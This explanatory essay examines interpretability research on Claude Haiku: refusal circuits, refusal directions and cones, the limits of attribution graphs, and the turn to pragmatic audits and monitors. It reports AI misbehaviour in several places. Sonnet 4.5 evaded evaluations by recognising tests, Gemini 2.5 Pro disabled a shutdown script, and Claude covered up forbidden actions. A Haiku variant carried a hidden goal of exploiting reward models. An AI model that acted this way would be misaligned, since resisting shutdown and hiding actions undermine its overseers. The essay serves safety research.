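To find out whether other refusals use the same features, Lindsey and colleagues looked at connections that hold across many texts. Harmful requests cover too many subjects for the researchers to filter the virtual weights as they did for addition, by keeping only features active on one narrow task. They instead used a corrected weight called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, which favours pairs of features that are active together:

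$$w^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ includes only the direct path through the residual stream, not paths through attention heads. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is at the same time.

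Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target has an activation of 4 on two tokens in every hundred and is otherwise silent. Three features could influence it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the fraction is 0.24 / 0.08 = 3, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. B has a larger weight but is never active alongside the target, so the formula correctly discards it. C switches the target off whenever C is active, so those two are never active together either. The formula therefore also discards C, even though C may be the main reason the target is usually inactive.

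*Circuit Tracing* reports that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. This matters for refusals because the bleach graph contains an inhibitory link from the refusal features to the warning features. The paper also reports that many feature pairs with extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores, because the score relies heavily on how often features are active together. A high score may therefore partly reflect that two subjects tend to appear in the same texts.

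Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections into and out of a general "harmful request" feature. They found that features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, feed into it, and that it feeds into refusal features in later layers. The features for particular harms are also active outside conversations with an assistant.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports attribution graphs for 200 prompts from Sorry-Bench, a dataset of varied harmful requests, and ranks the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to one another, as measured by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA).

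The range of prompts makes it unlikely that the general features are specific to cleaning products. But Lindsey and colleagues report no interventions on these several dozen features, so their role across the 200 prompts is inferred only from the graphs. The ranking also doesn't distinguish features that promote a refusal from features that oppose it. There is no matching ranking for harmless requests, so some of the features could matter whenever Haiku replies to a user. The graphs and the averaged connections agree, but both come from the same transcoder, so an error in the transcoder could affect both.

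### Where the general features came from

Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku learned many separate concepts of harm in pretraining, when it learned to predict text, and that finetuning it to behave as an assistant connected them to form a general one. They base this partly on where the features are active. Features for particular harms, such as hidden backdoors in software, are mostly active in text typical of pretraining, while the "harmful request" features are mostly active in dialogues where a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data also had very few refusal features.

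In its case study on refusals, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls its evidence about finetuning "suggestive". Its discussion section goes further, saying that the researchers "observed" that a model can acquire some forms of generalisation through finetuning. The paper reports no comparison of Haiku's features before and after finetuning, so the researchers did not observe Haiku acquiring any.

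The contexts in which a feature is active do not show when the model learned it. A "harmful request" feature would be most active in dialogues regardless of when the model learned it, because that is where users make requests. The evidence from the transcoders is also ambiguous, because a transcoder trained on few refusals is unlikely to learn features for them, whether or not the model has such features.

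Researchers can test the idea more directly on open models by comparing versions from different stages of training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three models that had only been pretrained. On average, these base models refused 48% of the requests, and their finetuned versions refused 90%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a direction taken from the finetuned model's activity also controlled refusals in the base model. Finetuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism those models already had.

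The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the requests before finetuning, but more bluntly and apparently by a different mechanism. Its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. The newer models' pretraining data may include chatbot refusals or artificial dialogues, which would have given those models some of the training that finetuning usually supplies.

Two later studies give finetuning a larger role. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal direction differed between base and finetuned models, while the direction for whether a statement is true was much the same. The finetuned model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's did not work well in the finetuned one. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared released versions of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. The base model had a negligible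 refusal direction, and a working one had appeared by the end of supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from example replies.

It is therefore plausible that finetuning built or reshaped much of Haiku's refusal mechanism. None of these comparisons tests the more specific claim that finetuning joined together concepts of particular harms that already existed. To test that claim, Anthropic would have to track the features and their connections through successive versions of Haiku.

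### One direction, several directions or redundant features

The features from the Sorry-Bench analysis fall loosely into groups with different meanings, based on what they write to the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. They contrast this result with an influential 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

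Researchers find that direction by averaging a model's activity on harmful requests and subtracting its average activity on harmless ones. This calculation gives one direction no matter how many mechanisms lie behind it. Changing the direction alters refusals on many different requests, which is evidence that it matters but does not rule out other directions that also matter.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

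$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also controls refusal, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Such combinations form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the model's later layers also expressed a perpendicular one less strongly. They therefore also required that removing either direction leave the other's expression unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this requirement. But the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A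 search for directions that can control refusal may also find some that the model seldom uses, a problem shared by strong interventions on features for familiar names.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two accounts. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but weren't the same. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusals differed in their wording. For example, one direction produced short expressions of confusion, and another made the model stress that it isn't human.

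At the strength reported for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. This leaves little room for differences between directions, but the paper describes a similar pattern at lower strengths. Sparse autoencoders also showed a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger number tied to particular styles or subjects. Removing the direction for safety refusals left some other kinds of refusal in place, so the shared core does not explain all refusals.

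This resembles what Lindsey and colleagues call a "funnel", in which many features for specific harms feed a few general ones, which trigger a standard form of refusal. They leave open how narrow the funnel is in Haiku. They also suggest that the single direction found in earlier work may represent harm in general more than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, supports distinguishing harm from refusal. In the languages where three models did worst, the researchers traced the failure to a collapsed representation of harm rather than a misplaced refusal direction.

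Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundant features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that stay inactive during a normal refusal and become active only when the researchers suppress others. An attribution graph cannot show them because it includes only features that are active on the prompt. If Haiku has similar features, even an accurate graph of a refusal would leave out part of what makes the refusal robust.

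The number of directions also depends on how developers train a model and how researchers count them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models after a defensive form of training. In each model, four to six directions could individually reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, but only two or three could reduce it to below 10%.

Labunets traces the tendency towards a single direction to the repetitive openings of refusals in training data. Each example pushes the model's activity towards the first word of the desired reply, so if every refusal starts with the same word, the pushes are nearly parallel. Labunets measures their variety by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the first words themselves, it is

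$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. If all begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. With ten equally common openings, it is 10. In Labunets's finetuning experiments, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the model's activity and with refusals that were harder to remove.

By this reasoning, Haiku's refusals should be concentrated in a few directions because it tends to open them with "I apologize." The several dozen features from Sorry-Bench are consistent with this, because a transcoder can split one direction into many features. The features group loosely by meaning, which suggests more than one direction, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report changing each group separately to see whether it affects a different kind of refusal.

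## How much of the model the method reaches, and what that means for safety

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from that quarter. The case studies are enough to show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but judging whether a model is safe also requires knowing about the other three quarters and about prompts nobody has tried.

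### What the one-quarter figure measures

The one-quarter figure depends on what Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. Because they chose the prompts, it doesn't measure how much of Haiku's behavior they understand. The explanations counted as successes are also incomplete. They write that even their published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

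The method works poorly on some prompts. Each graph explains one output token, so the method works best when the answer depends on a single word, such as "Austin". A long, reasoned reply may have no such word. Longer prompts also produce larger graphs, and Anthropic wrote in its public summary that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for prompts of tens of words. Long chains of steps are also harder to trace, because there are more places where the path can end in an error node.

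### What selection does to a general claim

Suppose Haiku handles 40 of 100 prompts with a tidy chain of steps and the other 60 with a tangle of small associations. If the graphs are readable for 20 of the tidy cases and 5 of the tangled ones, then 20 of the 25 readable graphs show tidy chains. Someone who saw only those 25 graphs would conclude that Haiku usually works in tidy steps, when it does so on only 40 of the 100 prompts.

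The numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is likely because a mechanism with few parts is easier to read. This bias weakens the paper's broader statements, such as that Haiku's internal computations are "highly abstract", but not the 20 tidy cases themselves, just as the "Sacramento" result holds no matter how many other prompts the team set aside.

An existence proof fails if the tools produce convincing mechanisms where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this risk to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests that each have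 a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Méloux and colleagues say that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, give its uncertainty, and test it against a stated alternative. For attribution graphs, one good comparison would be to run the same procedure on a network with random weights and count how many of the resulting graphs are readable.

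This warning is most serious for claims that rest on a graph alone. A network with random weights can't name the capital of California, so the swap tests need a different control, such as changing random features in the same trained model. Birardi and Paulo's test on Gemma 2 2B included this control, and changing random features hardly ever produced the target capital.

### The 50% figure belongs to another model

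In *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model matches the underlying model's outputs in about 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this figure on 18L, not Haiku, using only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The introduction gives the figure without naming the model, so readers could easily think that the replacement model gives the same answer as Haiku half the time.

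The result doesn't carry over to Haiku, whose transcoder is less accurate. It may not describe 18L on ordinary text either, because the test excluded confident predictions, which made it harder, and wrong predictions, which may have made it easier.

The 50% figure also doesn't measure how often a graph is right, because each graph comes from a local replacement model, which always matches the original model on the prompt it was built for.

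Several of the papers' percentages are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | Prompts tried that gave the researchers satisfying insight | The Haiku studies |
| About 50% | Selected tokens on which the full replacement model's top choice matched the original's | 18L |
| About half | Poems in which the researchers found planned-word features | Haiku |
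| About 80% | Influence on the output that remains after pruning | A typical graph |

### What frozen attention hides

When prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku outputs "grand" (large). The graph contains features for "small", for antonyms and for "large". The antonym features appear to act by changing where attention heads attend. The graph can show information about "small" moving to the end of the sentence, but not that the request for an opposite changed which information the heads moved.

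A word that matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns can look unimportant in an attribution graph, and pruning can remove it altogether. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, "National" has minimal influence on 18L's answer according to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly to the attention patterns.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later addressed this by breaking down the attention score, the number that determines how strongly a head draws on a given position. The position that receives information supplies a "query", and the position it might draw on supplies a "key". Leaving aside rescaling and reconstruction errors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

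$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, M_{ij}\, k_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $k_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $M_{ij}$ is a number that depends on the head's weights. Together, the two features increase attention if $M_{ij}$ is positive and reduce it if $M_{ij}$ is negative.

### Wrong answers to harmful questions

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of analysis to study why Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to have bad intentions. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

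Haiku still seemed to represent which option was right, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. Normally, certain attention heads use this feature to find the right option and carry its letter forward. After a harmful statement, the same heads often attended to the wrong option instead.

The researchers traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active in ordinary conversations when an assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. At the query position, this feature interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the options. In one head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

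The following invented scores show how this could change the answer:

| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" with "need an answer" | +4 | +1 |
| "Harm detection" with "refuse and redirect" | −4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | +0.5 |

The head attends slightly more to the wrong option, although the right one has the stronger "correct answer" signal. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature removes the second row, and the right option then leads 4 to 1. When the researchers suppressed this feature in Haiku, accuracy rose to 93%. Changing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

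Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, as expected from the table. But making the right option seem less harmful did not reliably help, although the simple account implies that it should. The researchers think Haiku's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the model's activity that their features don't capture. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

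Haiku's accuracy of 48.1% is about chance, so it wasn't consistently picking the wrong option, as it would if it had a reliable strategy of misleading the user. Muddled attention explains the result without such a strategy, though it doesn't rule one out on particular questions.

This case is difficult for someone auditing a model. Haiku represented the right answers but gave wrong ones, with no indication to the user. A graph made with the March 2025 method would show heads carrying the wrong letter forward, but not how "refuse and redirect" steered those heads away from the right letter.

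### Why a silent feature leaves no trace

Attribution graphs include only active features, so they can't show why a feature stayed inactive. Suppose a refusal feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives +2.0 from a feature for a dangerous chemical and −1.8 from a feature for fiction. The total is 0.2, so the refusal feature stays inactive. The −1.8 input explains why the model didn't refuse, but the graph leaves out the refusal feature and both edges leading to it.

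A researcher could still calculate the inputs to an inactive feature, but it is hard to know which one to examine because nearly all of the transcoder's 30 million features are inactive at any given token. Comparing two prompts narrows the search. The "can't answer" features are strongly active when someone asks about the fictitious Michael Batkin, so Lindsey and colleagues knew to look for what suppressed them when the question was about Michael Jordan. This approach requires a second prompt that activates the feature and a reason to compare the two prompts.

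Safety researchers often need to explain why a model failed to do something. For instance, when a jailbreak prompt gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, they need to know why the refusal features didn't become active. A graph of the successful jailbreak is not enough by itself to explain this.

### What finding no problem would be worth

Lindsey and colleagues write that their methods can sometimes reveal concerning "thought processes" that aren't clear from a model's responses. But they would treat finding no problem as only modest evidence that a model is safe.

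An attribution graph that shows no sign of bad behavior doesn't rule it out. A step that doesn't appear in the graph may still have happened, as with carrying in addition, and the model might behave badly only on prompts that nobody traced.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a certain problem, and let $d$ be the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability of a problem after finding nothing is

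$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the prior probability of a problem ($p$) is 20% and the chance of detecting it if it exists ($d$) is 25%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 16%. If $d$ were 90%, it would fall to about 2%. The 25% is taken from the one-quarter figure for illustration, but nobody has measured how often attribution graphs detect a real problem. The rate would probably be lower for behaviour that depends on attention or on a refusal that never happened.

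Finding a problem is more informative than finding none, because researchers can test the finding. They did so with the Haiku variant trained to exploit biases in reward models. But they already knew about its hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would detect one they didn't know about.

### Google DeepMind's case for a pragmatic approach

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, say they were disappointed by how slowly researchers, including themselves, were getting closer to a full account of a network. They didn't argue that interpretability had found nothing. But they say most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. They also mention self-repair, in which a model compensates for damage to one part, so suppressing a component gives a misleading picture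 of what it normally does.

They now want researchers to measure progress by "proxy tasks", concrete tests of whether a method helps with a problem that matters for safety. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

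That direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without any circuit tracing, and it worked better than features from sparse autoencoders. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that in such experiments the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause some of it, though they don't think this happened with Sonnet. Knowing the mechanism would help settle such doubts, which is a reason to keep tools like attribution graphs available.

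In another case, the DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Smith and colleagues list the discovery of "implicit planning" among the field's successes, and a footnote credits it to cross-layer transcoders. This almost certainly refers to the rhyme study or closely related work. They think such successes came from a useful but very incomplete understanding, and they don't cite the Haiku case studies as a reason for changing direction. They recommend attribution graphs as a "standard tool" for anyone who already has a trained cross-layer transcoder and can produce graphs easily. Otherwise,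 they would start with simpler methods.

They also prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the vocabulary of interpretability. A researcher might find that a feature affects a model and seems, from its examples, to represent awareness of being tested. They write that this is weaker evidence than finding that a direction taken from prompts about testing changes how often the model blackmails someone. The swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" meets this standard.

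The strongest case for continuing the slower work is that nobody can predict which basic discoveries will prove useful. One reader commented on the post that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Smith and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and report that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They are arguing about where one more researcher would help most, and they write that reverse-engineering should remain one of several approaches.

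### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives reasons that have more to do with newer models than with the limits of older tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

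These reasons don't refer to the Haiku case studies and aren't evidence against them. If anything, they make the original question more pressing. Haiku inferred "Texas" without writing it, and a more capable model could do the same with a step that matters for safety. But an investigator searching long transcripts can't spend hours on each word.

Anthropic has therefore turned to methods that cover more text but explain less of the mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

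A description like this can suggest what a model represents at one point, but it doesn't trace the steps that led there. It may also be wrong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the two copies for reconstructing the activity, and nothing in the training directly requires the text to be faithful. They therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

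Attribution graphs remain in use alongside these tools. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner described assembling features into graphs as routine among researchers.

Some researchers think the field abandoned the ambitious programme too soon. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that neurons are too tangled to interpret. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak tools. With later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, says researchers can now understand most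 neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

If that is right, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas question in Llama, and wouldn't have to worry about whether a transcoder computes in the same way as the model. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, researchers using graphs made from neurons would still need a way to explain attention patterns and to account for what a model didn't do.
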